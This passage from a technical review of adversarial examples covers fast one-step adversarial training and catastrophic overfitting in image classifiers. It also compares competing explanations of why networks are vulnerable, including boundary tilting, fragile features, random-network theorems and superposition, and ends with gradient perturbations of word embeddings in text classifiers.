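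The third row gives the loss reached by the one-step attack as a percentage of the loss reached by an iterative attack. It was 19% on the ordinary network and only 7% on the trained one. (The true maximum loss is unknown and may be higher, in which case these percentages are lower still.) The paper's wording, that the one-step attack gets "within 19%" of the highest possible loss, could be misread as meaning that the attack reached 81% of it. The iterative and one-step perturbations also became almost perpendicular after training. The trained network's gradient was longer on average (last row), so the loss had not merely become flat around each image.

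Examples made on the trained network were also weaker against other networks. They fooled an ordinary Inception v4 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for examples made on an ordinary Inception v3. So the training had partly taught the network to produce weak perturbations rather than to resist strong ones.

### A random step before the gradient

If the gradient misleads only close to the clean image, the attacker can move away before computing it. Tramèr and colleagues proposed an attack that does this:

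x′ = x + α·(random signs)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α)·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x′, y))

With α = ε/2, the random step and the gradient step each use half of the permitted change. In the one-pixel example, the random step moves the pixel to 4 or −4. The gradient points toward the adversarial example from both positions. From 4, the gradient step reaches it at 8, but from −4 it only returns to the clean image. The attack therefore succeeds half the time, while FGSM never succeeds.

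On ImageNet, with the least likely label as the target, this attack raised the trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. It needs only one gradient but did better than a two-step iterative attack, which reached 58.3%. Close to the clean image, the network's gradient was a worse guide than a random direction. On the ordinary network, the two-step attack was stronger, with an error rate of 86.3% against 80.0%.

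A convolutional network trained on MNIST with the new attack was still vulnerable to PGD. It correctly classified more than 90% of the new attack's examples, but only 18.0% of those made by PGD with 20 steps.

To address this, Tramèr and colleagues took some of the training perturbations from other, fixed networks, so the network being trained could not weaken them by changing its own gradient. For Inception v3, the error rate under the strongest transferred attack fell from 40.8% to about 34%, but the error rate on clean images rose from 22.0% to about 24%. The method did not help against white-box iterative attacks.

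### The return of one-step training in 2020

By then, most researchers who wanted robust networks trained them on PGD examples, which multiplies the computation needed for training by roughly the number of attack steps. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that a small change to FGSM training could give much of the same robustness with far less computation. They started each perturbation at a random point anywhere in the box, took one signed step of size α, and clipped the result to the box.

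They got this idea from "free" adversarial training, a 2019 method that resembles FGSM training but produced networks that resisted PGD. It starts each perturbation from the previous one, which was computed for a different batch of images and so shouldn't be particularly useful. They guessed that any starting point other than the clean image would work. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. The PGD test used 50 steps and ten restarts.

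| Training attack | Step size α | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM from the previous perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
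| PGD with seven steps | not given | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues say the random-start method is as effective as PGD training, but in their results it scores more than four points lower when both use the same fast training techniques, such as cyclic learning rates and half-precision arithmetic. Those techniques also account for most of the reported speed-up. They cut the time PGD training needed to reach 45% accuracy under attack from about 83 hours to 17 minutes, though the network was also different. One-step training cut it further, to six minutes.

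As in 2016, masked gradients could have made the networks look more robust than they were. The group therefore trained small MNIST networks and used an exact verification method, which proves for each digit whether an adversarial example exists within a limit. At ε = 0.1, it proved 96.8% accuracy for the network trained with one step and 96.7% for the one trained with PGD, so masked gradients did not explain the robustness of at least these networks.

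The new version starts from a random point anywhere in the box, whereas Tramèr and colleagues' version started from a random corner of a box half as wide. It also takes a full gradient step instead of half of one. In ten MNIST runs at ε = 0.3, networks trained with the older version averaged 34.58% accuracy under PGD, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Those trained with the new version averaged 86.21%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points. The wider start accounted for most of the improvement.

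### Catastrophic overfitting

Two of the one-step runs in the CIFAR-10 table ended with zero accuracy under PGD. Both networks had become fairly robust during training, then lost all of that robustness within a couple of epochs (passes through the training images), while their accuracy on FGSM examples rose sharply. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD collapses on the training images as well as on new ones, so the network is overfitting to the attack rather than to the images. The researchers suggested checking accuracy on a small batch with a five-step PGD attack after each epoch and stopping training when it collapses. For FGSM from the clean image, this gave 38.86% accuracy under PGD but reduced clean accuracy to 71.14%.

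Wong and colleagues suspected that the collapse came from a lack of variety in the training examples. FGSM from the clean image produces only corners of the box of allowed changes. A random start followed by a step of 2ε does the same, because the step carries every pixel to or past the edge of the box and clipping returns it to the edge. When they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, more of the pixel changes lay between zero and ε than for a robust network, which fits their suspicion.

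Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested the idea by training with PGD but forcing every perturbation into a corner of the box. Accuracy under attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. Training only on corners therefore does no harm if PGD takes several steps to choose the right corner.

They proposed that a random start helps because it makes perturbations shorter. If r is the step size divided by ε, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

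ε·√(1/3 + r²/2 − r³/6)

For Wong and colleagues' preferred r of 1.25, this is 0.89ε, or about 7 grey levels when ε is 8. For r = 2 it is ε, the same as for FGSM from the clean image, and training with that value had collapsed. The linear approximation should be more accurate over the shorter distance. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with plain FGSM, using a step of 7 grey levels and no random start. With early stopping, they got 45.35% accuracy under PGD, nearly the same as the 45.60% from a random start. A plain step of 8 gave 36.35%.

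### Local linearity

Shorter steps only move the collapse to a larger ε. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-10 experiments, one-step training worked up to ε = 9/255 with a random start, compared with 6/255 without it, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero. To see what changes when a network collapses, they measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradients at a clean image and at a random point in the box around it. If the loss is linear throughout the box, the alignment is 1 and FGSM finds the best perturbation.

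In one run with ε = 8/255, the collapse came around epoch 23:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |

Up to that point, PGD's loss had never been more than 5% above FGSM's, so the single step was a good substitute for the full attack. The alignment then fell within one epoch. This is gradient masking again, but here we know when in training it began. A network can be close to linear in the box for most of its training and then lose that property.

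The pair also produced a collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters, small enough to inspect. One filter had turned into a Laplace filter, which compares each pixel with its neighbours. Its output is close to zero on smooth areas and large on noise, so even faint noise switched many of the units after it on or off, and each switch changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find such filters in deep networks, so the mechanism there may be different.

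Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus the cosine to the training loss. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 for every ε they tried, up to 32/255. This is good evidence for the local-linearity account, because the penalty acts only on alignment. But the penalty contains a gradient that training has to differentiate, which made FGSM training take about three times as long.

On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at ε = 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, training with a random start collapsed after three epochs but plain FGSM training did not, the reverse of what the pair had seen on smaller images. They did not have the resources to repeat the run with other random seeds.

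### More noise and no clipping

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, found a cheaper way to prevent the collapse. Their method, N-FGSM, adds uniform noise of up to 2ε to each pixel, computes the gradient there, takes a full step of ε and leaves the result unclipped. They treat the noise as a change to the training image and only the gradient step as the attack.

Clipping can cancel much of the gradient step. Suppose ε = 8, the noise has brightened a pixel by 6 grey levels, and the gradient step would brighten it by another 8. Clipping reduces the total from 14 to 8, so the gradient step adds only 2. Stronger noise makes this happen more often and leaves the perturbation closer to plain noise. Without clipping, the pixel keeps the full gradient step. The group found that both changes mattered, and that larger values of ε needed stronger noise.

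On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house-number photographs, N-FGSM matched or exceeded GradAlign's accuracy under PGD with about a third of the computation. In the same comparison, the 2020 random start already failed at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where both earlier papers had found that it worked. Wong and colleagues had warned that the learning-rate schedule and the number of epochs could cause a collapse, so a published limit on ε probably holds only for a particular training recipe.

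N-FGSM is hard to reconcile with the idea that shorter perturbations prevent collapse. If the step's direction is unrelated to the noise, the root-mean-square change per pixel is ε·√(4/3 + 1), or about 1.5ε, compared with ε for plain FGSM. But N-FGSM is consistent with the broader explanation based on linearity. After training with it, the loss surface around an image looked as smooth as after training with GradAlign, while plain FGSM left it distorted. De Jorge and colleagues concluded that strong noise smooths the loss indirectly.

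*Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) supports this with measurements of alignment. Adding noise raised alignment on CIFAR-10, but three other common ways of varying training images did not: cutting out patches, pasting in patches from other images, and blending two images. The paper also reports a noise-sensitive Laplace filter after plain FGSM training, but none after training with GradAlign.

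### Step sizes that follow the curvature

Later work has mostly tried to choose a better step size during training. A 2025 method by Zhao and colleagues sets the step size for each image according to how closely the starting noise agrees with the gradient. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) studied how a fixed step size affects the network.

Teymourian and colleagues took a collapsed network trained at a fixed ε, such as 8/255, and attacked it with FGSM at many other values. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255, rather than falling steadily as ε grew. The network had learned to classify correctly near where training perturbations usually landed, but not between those points and the clean image. They call this epsilon overfitting. It would explain why PGD finds so many intermediate pixel changes on collapsed networks, and it resembles the 2016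 finding that a network trained at one ε resisted only that ε.

Varying the step length is unlikely to solve the problem completely, however. Kurakin and colleagues had drawn ε at random for every training image, and their network still had only 1.5% accuracy under the iterative attack. They computed each perturbation from the gradient at the clean image, so a misleading gradient would have weakened all of them, whatever their length.

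SORA combines a random start with a step size that depends on how the loss curves. One-step training already computes an input gradient at the starting point, and the backward pass for the weight update can supply another at the adversarial example with almost no extra computation. Comparing the two gradients shows how much the slope has changed along the step. If the slope has halved, a quadratic approximation puts the peak of the loss at twice that distance, so a longer step is safe, but if it has fallen to zero, the step has reached the peak. SORA keeps a running average of this change, uses it to set the maximum step size for the next batch, and draws each pixel's step at random between zero and that maximum.

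The cosine between the same two gradients also gives an early warning of the collapse. In one CIFAR-10 run with FGSM, it began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's alignment measure dropped at the same time but needs an extra gradient computation. Fifty batches is a fraction of an epoch, but a training program could use the warning to shorten the step before the collapse.

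Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA consistently prevented catastrophic overfitting across datasets and architectures, including on medical images, and matched or exceeded the robustness of earlier one-step methods with higher clean accuracy. They used the same settings throughout and gave each competing method the single best configuration from its earlier publication. This fairly tests how methods perform without tuning, which matters because one-step training is meant to save computation, but it may understate the performance of competitors that need different settings for each dataset.

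## From 2016: rival explanations and theorems about single gradient steps

The success of one-step attacks doesn't prove Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that near-linearity is the main reason adversarial examples exist. A network could misclassify points close to every image for some other reason, and the gradient might simply be a convenient way to find those points.

### Objections to the linear explanation

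In the 2014 argument, the worst shift in a linear model's score, εmn, grows in proportion to the number of pixels, n. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, first objected that the clean score w·x also grows in proportion to n if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, so the shift does not grow relative to the score.

They tested this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which gives the classifier 51 times as many inputs. A linear support vector machine had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. To make it misclassify 99% of the digits, they needed perturbations with a Euclidean length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

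However, an enlarged digit contains no more detail than the original. Neighbouring weights are nearly equal, so their contributions add up on the clean image as well as on the perturbation. If the weights were unrelated to the image, their contributions to the clean score would mostly cancel, and the score would grow only with √n while the worst shift still grew with n. The effect of extra pixels therefore depends on how well the weights match the image.

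Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples. The images are 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. After training on 5,000 images of each class, the classifier ignored the left half and weighted all the pixels on the right about equally. A step along its gradient turns the black half grey and then white, which changes the image's true class. Under the max norm, reaching the boundary takes an ε of about 0.5, which is a large change. The 2014 paper claimed only that a linear model with enough inputs *can* have adversarial examples, but it offered no way to predict which classes of image would have them.

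Their last objection was that linear classifiers on MNIST fail differently from deep networks. Fooling the linear classifiers took a visible change that looked roughly like the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. The change that made a deep network label the panda a gibbon was invisible in the image and looked like noise when viewed on its own.

### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that real images occupy only a thin part of the space of possible images. A boundary can separate the classes well and still run very close to the images in a direction in which they hardly vary.

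Suppose a classifier has two inputs. The first averages 1 for one label and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages zero for both labels, with a standard deviation of 0.001. If both inputs are normally distributed, a classifier with weights (1, 0) is right 84.1% of the time, and the average example of each label is 1 away from the boundary. With weights (1, 100), the classifier is still right 84.0% of the time, because the second input typically changes the score by only 0.1. But the average example is now only 0.01 from the boundary, and an attacker can reach it by changing the second input by ten times its standard deviation.

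Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting. They measured it by the angle between a classifier's weights and those of the nearest-centroid classifier, which picks the label whose average image is closest. The angle in the example is 89.4°. They proved that a linear classifier can tilt to nearly 90° with almost no effect on its accuracy if the data have a direction of very low variance.

In their experiments, overfitting produced such tilts. When they replaced 5% of the half-black and half-white images with pure noise, a well-regularised classifier tilted by about 3°. Without regularisation, the classifier fitted every training image, including the noise, and tilted by about 87°. Although this classifier was linear, its adversarial perturbations were barely visible and looked like noise, as the panda's had. On images of 3s and 7s, the tilt rose from about 4° to 83° as they weakened the regularisation,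 and the error rate on new digits was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation.

They suggested that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, but did not test a deep network. One of their results doesn't fit the suggestion very well. When they normalised each pixel before training, a standard preprocessing step, the classifier tilted by about 86° but still generalised well, with an error rate of only 1.2% on new digits.

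Boundary tilting is compatible with the 2014 account of why a single gradient step works. In a linear model, the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary whether or not the boundary is tilted. Tilting adds a reason why the boundary is so close to the data.

### High-dimensional geometry

Another group of explanations uses only the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, as David Choi had suggested at the 2014 reading group. Suppose inputs follow a standard normal distribution in d dimensions and a classifier divides the space into two equally likely labels. If the boundary is flat, an input's distance from it is the absolute value of one normally distributed number. About 95% of inputs are therefore within a distance of 2 of the boundary, while the typical length of an input is √d, or 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image. By the isoperimetric inequality, no other equal division leaves fewer inputs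 within a distance of 2 of the opposite label. For any such classifier, nearly every input is therefore close to either an error or a correctly classified input of the other class.

Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, point out that this argument clarifies why adversarial examples are everywhere but not why FGSM finds them so easily. It holds for a boundary of any shape, including one so contorted that the gradient does not indicate where the nearest crossing is.

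Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) objected in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that researchers can train reasonably robust classifiers on standard datasets, which would be impossible if geometry made errors unavoidable. The theorem also assumes that inputs spread out in all directions, which isn't true of real images if they occupy a thin part of the space.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives dimension another role. It attributes adversarial examples to the high dimension of "machine perceptual manifolds", roughly the sets of inputs that a network classifies as one kind of thing, and proposes that removing the examples may require lowering that dimension. Stutz and colleagues found in 2019 that adversarial examples also exist inside the region of real images, so another idea the 2026 paper reviews, that networks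 fail only outside that region, can't be the whole explanation.

### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable because they learn patterns that really do predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of 1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above 0. It is robustly useful if the average stays above 0 even when an attacker applies the worst permitted perturbation to every image. A fragile feature (they say "non-robust") is useful but not robustly useful.

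A small change to the two-input classifier illustrates this. The second input now averages 0.002 for one label and −0.002 for the other, with the same standard deviation of 0.001. On its own, it predicts the label correctly 97.7% of the time, more often than the first input does. The most accurate classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2000) and is right 98.7% of the time, but its boundary is 0.0025 away from the average input. The boundary is tilted even further than before, this time without overfitting. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, regardless of which input provides it.

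In a similar model with normally distributed data, Ilyas and colleagues showed that adversarial training has the same effect as adding some variance in every direction. This reduces the classifier's reliance on directions with very little variance. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) had similarly conjectured that adversarial training prevents the classifier's boundary from tilting along low-variance directions.

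### The relabelling experiment

If adversarial perturbations consist of useful features, a network should be able to learn from them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network, a ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target label for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that replaces each label with the next one on the list.
3. Run PGD for 100 steps to make the network output the target, with a limit of 0.5 on the perturbation's Euclidean length.
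4. Store the altered image with the target as its label.
5. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way.
6. Test the new network on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

The limit of 0.5 allows a root-mean-square change of about two grey levels, so an altered image of a cat still looks like a cat. Under the fixed rule its label is "deer", and every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person. The group repeated the experiment with a limit of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad animal classes. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test images.

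| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next label on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Under the fixed rule, a network that relied on the visible shape of a cat would label ordinary test cats "deer" and score close to zero. The trained network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for ordinary images. Perturbations that exploited only accidental quirks of the first network would not have helped it classify new images.

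This is strong evidence against overfitting as the sole cause. It is less informative about FGSM, because the group used 100 small Euclidean steps and a single sign step might contain less of the same information.

A companion experiment tried to remove the fragile features from the data. For each CIFAR-10 training image, the group picked another image at random and changed it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network had nearly the same values for both. They gave the changed image the training image's label. The changed image should therefore contain the features that the robust network uses, and its other features should be unrelated to the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network.

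| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images built from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images built from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Here ε limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Ordinary training on the filtered images gave a moderately robust network, so ordinary training does not always produce extremely fragile networks. This network was still much less robust than an adversarially trained one, so either the filtering was imperfect or the training method matters too.

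### Why fragile features predict transfer

Fragile features are properties of the data, so networks trained on different samples of the same kind of image should learn many of the same ones. A perturbation that reverses these features in one network should then reverse them in another. A version of this already occurred in the relabelling experiment, where the second network learned features from the first network's perturbations, and any ordinary network could also find those features in real images.

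Ilyas and colleagues also predicted that some architectures would be better than others at learning the features that a ResNet-50 uses. These architectures should do well when trained on the relabelled images, and networks of the same design trained normally should be easy to fool with the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The group tried five architectures and found that accuracy after training on the relabelled images did predict the transfer rate. Five architectures provide only weak evidence of a correlation, but the test could have contradicted the prediction.

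Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer, and found that a network could not learn a good classifier from them. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reported in *Discussion and Author Responses* that his dataset falls close to the same trend line as the five architectures.

The account also fits the results of Tramèr and colleagues on an artificial dataset, where adversarial examples failed to transfer between a linear and a quadratic model that relied on different features. It is harder to reconcile with the nearly perpendicular gradients that Liu and colleagues measured on ImageNet. If networks share fragile features, those features can make up only a small part of each network's gradient at the clean image, and the theory doesn't predict how large that part should be.

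### Criticism of the fragile-feature account

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that robust features can also help the second network in the random-target version. Engstrom and colleagues explain this using a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. When target labels are assigned at random, the feature is useless for predicting them. But if the attack can move the feature by 0.1 towards the target, it averages 0.1 over images labelled "cat" and −0.1 over images labelled "dog". A network can then learn the correct rule from this feature, even though no small perturbation could reverse its sign.

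The fixed relabeling rule prevents this. If it swaps the cat and dog labels, the attack moves the feature only from 1 to 0.9 for cats and from −1 to −0.9 for dogs. The feature still indicates the original class, so a network that learned to use it from the swapped labels would fail on ordinary images. The 43.7% result is therefore better evidence than the higher 63.3% result.

Eric Wallace suggested that the second network copies the first, since a model can learn from another model's answers even when they are wrong. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiments also work across different architectures, so the second network can't be copying weights. It could be copying features, as they had claimed, but those features would help on new images only if they were useful there.

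Nakkiran mainly argued that some adversarial examples are "just bugs". On his artificial dataset, ordinary networks became vulnerable only if the training set contained wrong labels or the networks overfitted. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that such cases exist and said they had never meant to exclude them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also distinguishes perturbations that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights. Such bugs should transfer poorly to other networks.

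*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features are useful in general. Ilyas and colleagues extracted them with networks trained on labelled images and tested them on the same kind of task, so their results don't show whether the features are useful for other kinds of learning.

### Theorems about a single gradient step

The linear explanation gained a different kind of support in 2021, when mathematicians began to prove that one gradient step can fool certain networks. The linear case shows why. Let f(x) = b·x, let the sign of f(x) be the label, and let x have length √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size. If b points in a random direction, the terms of b·x mostly cancel, and f(x) has a typical size of ‖b‖₂. A step of length 1 along b changes f by exactly ‖b‖₂, so a step of about this length can flip the sign. For a 224 × 224 colour image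 (d = 150,528), a step of length 1 is 1/388 of the input's length, or about 0.26%. For an MNIST digit, it is 3.6%.

Tanay and Griffin's first objection doesn't apply here, because random weights match the input no better than chance.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, extended this to networks with one layer of k hidden units:

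f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ aₗ·ψ(wₗ·x)

Here ψ is the activation function, the weights wₗ are random and normally distributed, and each aₗ is +1 or −1 at random. With high probability, such a network has three properties:

- The output f(x) is of order 1.
- The gradient's length is also of order 1.
- The curvature is at most of order 1/√d, apart from logarithmic factors, so the gradient barely changes until the input has moved a distance comparable to √d.

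Suppose the output is 1 and the gradient has length 1. A step of length 2 against the gradient should lower the output to −1. Even if the gradient changed on the way, the output would still end below zero as long as the change was less than half the gradient's length. In high dimensions the actual change over such a short distance is far smaller. (The third property applies to smooth activation functions. Rectified linear units have kinks, so for them the group bounded the change in the gradient directly.)

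Bubeck and colleagues see the theorem as theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis. They add that, for rectified linear units, a step along Σ aₗwₗ would work as well as one along the gradient. This direction doesn't depend on the input x, so adding or subtracting a single pattern can fool the network on different inputs.

Two later papers removed some of the restrictions. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved the result for deeper networks of rectified linear units, and Montanari and Wu dropped the upper limit on width.

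| Theorem | Random networks covered | Upper limit on width | Where f is nearly linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer | Less than exponential in d | In all directions around x |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Rectified linear units, fixed depth | Less than exponential in the narrowest layer | In all directions around x |
| Montanari and Wu | One or more hidden layers, general activations | None | Along the gradient |

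Montanari and Wu proved that extremely wide networks are not more robust than narrower ones. The limit on width had left open the possibility that they are, which was puzzling because they generalise about as well as narrower ones. The proof needs f to be nearly linear only along the gradient, a much weaker condition than near-linearity everywhere around the input.

In Bartlett and colleagues' theorem, the bound on the required step grows exponentially with the number of layers. They also proved that if depth grows as a suitable power of d, a random network can compute a nearly constant function, so no step can change the label.

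### From random to trained networks

All three theorems are about networks with random weights, as they are before training. Such a network has not learned fragile features or overfitted, so a single gradient step can succeed without either. But the theorems don't establish that trained networks fail for the same reason. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether training preserves the near-linearity. The low cosine similarity between one-step and iterative perturbations on Inception v3 suggests that it often doesn't at the distances attackers use.

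The theorems also use Euclidean steps along the gradient, whereas FGSM uses the gradient's sign. For a linear function with normally distributed weights, a sign step still changes the output by √(2/π), or about 80%, as much as a gradient step of the same Euclidean length. The first two theorems probably extend to sign steps, because they establish near-linearity in all directions. Montanari and Wu's condition covers only the gradient's direction, so their proof doesn't directly apply to sign steps.

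*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives the main result for trained networks. It covers networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, assuming that training continues until the network classifies every training example correctly. As Montanari and Wu summarise it, such networks are not robust if the number of training examples is at most about √d. That limit would be 28 training images for MNIST and 388 for 224 × 224 colour photographs, whereas the experiments used 50,000 or more.

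The direction used in the proof is the sum of the training inputs with label 1 minus the sum of those with label −1. If both labels have equally many examples, this is the direction from one class average to the other. Tramèr and colleagues used that direction to shift images of 3s and 7s without consulting any model. Because it depends only on the data, separately trained networks share a weakness to it.

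*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) addresses the theoretical question for convolutional networks, which most of the image experiments used.

### Features in superposition

The most recent explanations concern how networks store features. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes superposition, in which a layer represents many more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature also slightly activates others, an effect researchers call interference.

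Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that an attacker changes one feature by slightly perturbing all the features that overlap with it. Suppose 100 other features each overlap with the target feature by 0.1, some positively and some negatively. Changing each by 0.1 in the right direction shifts the target by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. This is the 2014 argument about many small changes, with features in place of pixels. It would also explain why perturbations look like noise, since the overlapping features don't need to have anything else in common.

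Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples, and found that adversarial training reduces it. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that this happens because adversarial training makes a network drop fragile features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the same space. In the paper's experiments, adversarially trained models consistently dropped more features than ordinary models did, and the dropped features had more interference on average than those the models kept. Many of the remaining features formed pairs that pointed in opposite directions, which minimises interference with the rest.

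This makes superposition and fragile features parts of one explanation, but they have different implications for larger networks. If superposition is the main cause of vulnerability, a network with enough dimensions to give every feature its own direction should be hard to fool. If fragile features in the data are the main cause, that network would still learn them and remain vulnerable. Superposition explains transfer only if separately trained networks crowd the same features together.

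### Which accounts are compatible

Montanari and Wu note that fragile features do not by themselves rule out near-linearity. The two-input classifier with weights (1, 2000) is linear, strongly tilted and dependent on a fragile feature, so tilting is compatible with both. A network of this kind would be vulnerable because of what it learned, and FGSM would succeed because the network's response is nearly linear.

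Tanay and Griffin's stronger suggestion is that deep networks' adversarial examples come from overfitting. This conflicts with the relabelling experiment, in which a new network learned from the perturbations how to classify ordinary images.

Ilyas and colleagues also reject near-linearity as a full explanation. Some adversarial examples lie where a linear approximation would not predict them, as Mądry and colleagues had found, and less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. These points count against linearity as the main cause of adversarial examples in trained networks, but not against its narrower role in explaining why one gradient is often enough to find them.

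## From 2016: gradient steps on word embeddings and other inputs

FGSM relies on being able to change every part of an input by a small amount. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but a word like "good" can only be kept or replaced, not moved slightly toward "bad".

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. It represents each token as a one-hot vector, with one entry for every item in the vocabulary, a 1 in the token's position and 0 everywhere else. Changing one of the zeros to 0.03 gives a vector that doesn't represent any token. The network's first layer converts each one-hot vector into an embedding, a shorter list of real numbers learned during training. The later layers work only with the embeddings, so backpropagation can compute a gradient with respect to them, as it does for pixels.

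Some researchers perturb the word embeddings rather than the words. This keeps the one-step calculation, but the resulting vectors can't be entered as text. Others use the gradient to choose a replacement word, which produces real text but requires a search through the vocabulary.

### A vocabulary of four words

Suppose a sentiment classifier has a vocabulary of four words with two-dimensional embeddings and correctly labels a review containing "good" as positive. At the embedding of "good", the gradient of the loss is g = (−0.8, 0.6). The table's last column is the dot product of g with the change in embedding, the first-order estimate of how much each swap would raise the loss.

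| Word | Embedding | Change from "good" | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | (1.0, 0.2) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| fine | (0.8, 0.5) | (−0.2, +0.3) | 0.34 |
| great | (1.4, −0.4) | (+0.4, −0.6) | −0.68 |
| awful | (−1.0, −0.3) | (−2.0, −0.5) | 1.30 |

With ε = 0.1, a step along the normalised gradient moves the embedding of "good" to (0.92, 0.26), and a sign step moves it to (0.9, 0.3). Neither point is the embedding of a word. The nearest word to both is still "good", so rounding to the nearest word would undo the attack. Changing ε wouldn't make either step land on another word, because each step follows a single line and none of the other three words lies on either line. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, so even a vocabulary of 100,000 words leaves nearly all of the space empty.

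### Training on perturbed embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, accepted that their perturbed embeddings matched no word and assumed that an attacker would have no access to the embedding layer. They therefore presented their method as a way to make a text classifier more accurate on ordinary text, rather than as a defence.

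Their classifier was an LSTM, a network that processes words in order and keeps a running memory of what came before. Each training step works as follows:

1. Normalise the embeddings. In each dimension, subtract the mean over the vocabulary and divide by the standard deviation, giving frequent words more weight in both.
2. Join the normalised embeddings of all the words in the text into one long vector, s.
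3. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to s.
4. Set the perturbation to r = ε·g/‖g‖₂.
5. Treating r as fixed, update the weights to reduce J(θ, s, y) + J(θ, s + r, y), the sum of the clean and the adversarial loss.

Without the normalisation, the network could make the perturbation harmless without becoming more robust. If it doubled every embedding and halved the weights of the next layer, its predictions would stay the same, but a perturbation of length ε would have half the effect. Image classifiers can't do this because the pixel range is fixed. Normalisation similarly fixes the scale of the embeddings. It did not improve accuracy by itself, since the error rate on film reviews with no adversarial training was 7.39% with normalisation and 7.33% without it.

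Step 4 is the fast gradient method. Miyato and colleagues don't explain why they used it instead of the sign of the gradient, but there are good reasons to prefer it for text. A single embedding coordinate usually has no meaning by itself and no natural limit like a pixel's range. In an ordinary network, you could rotate all the embeddings and adjust the next layer to match without changing any prediction. The fast gradient method's Euclidean step would rotate with the embeddings, but the sign step would change direction relative to the words.

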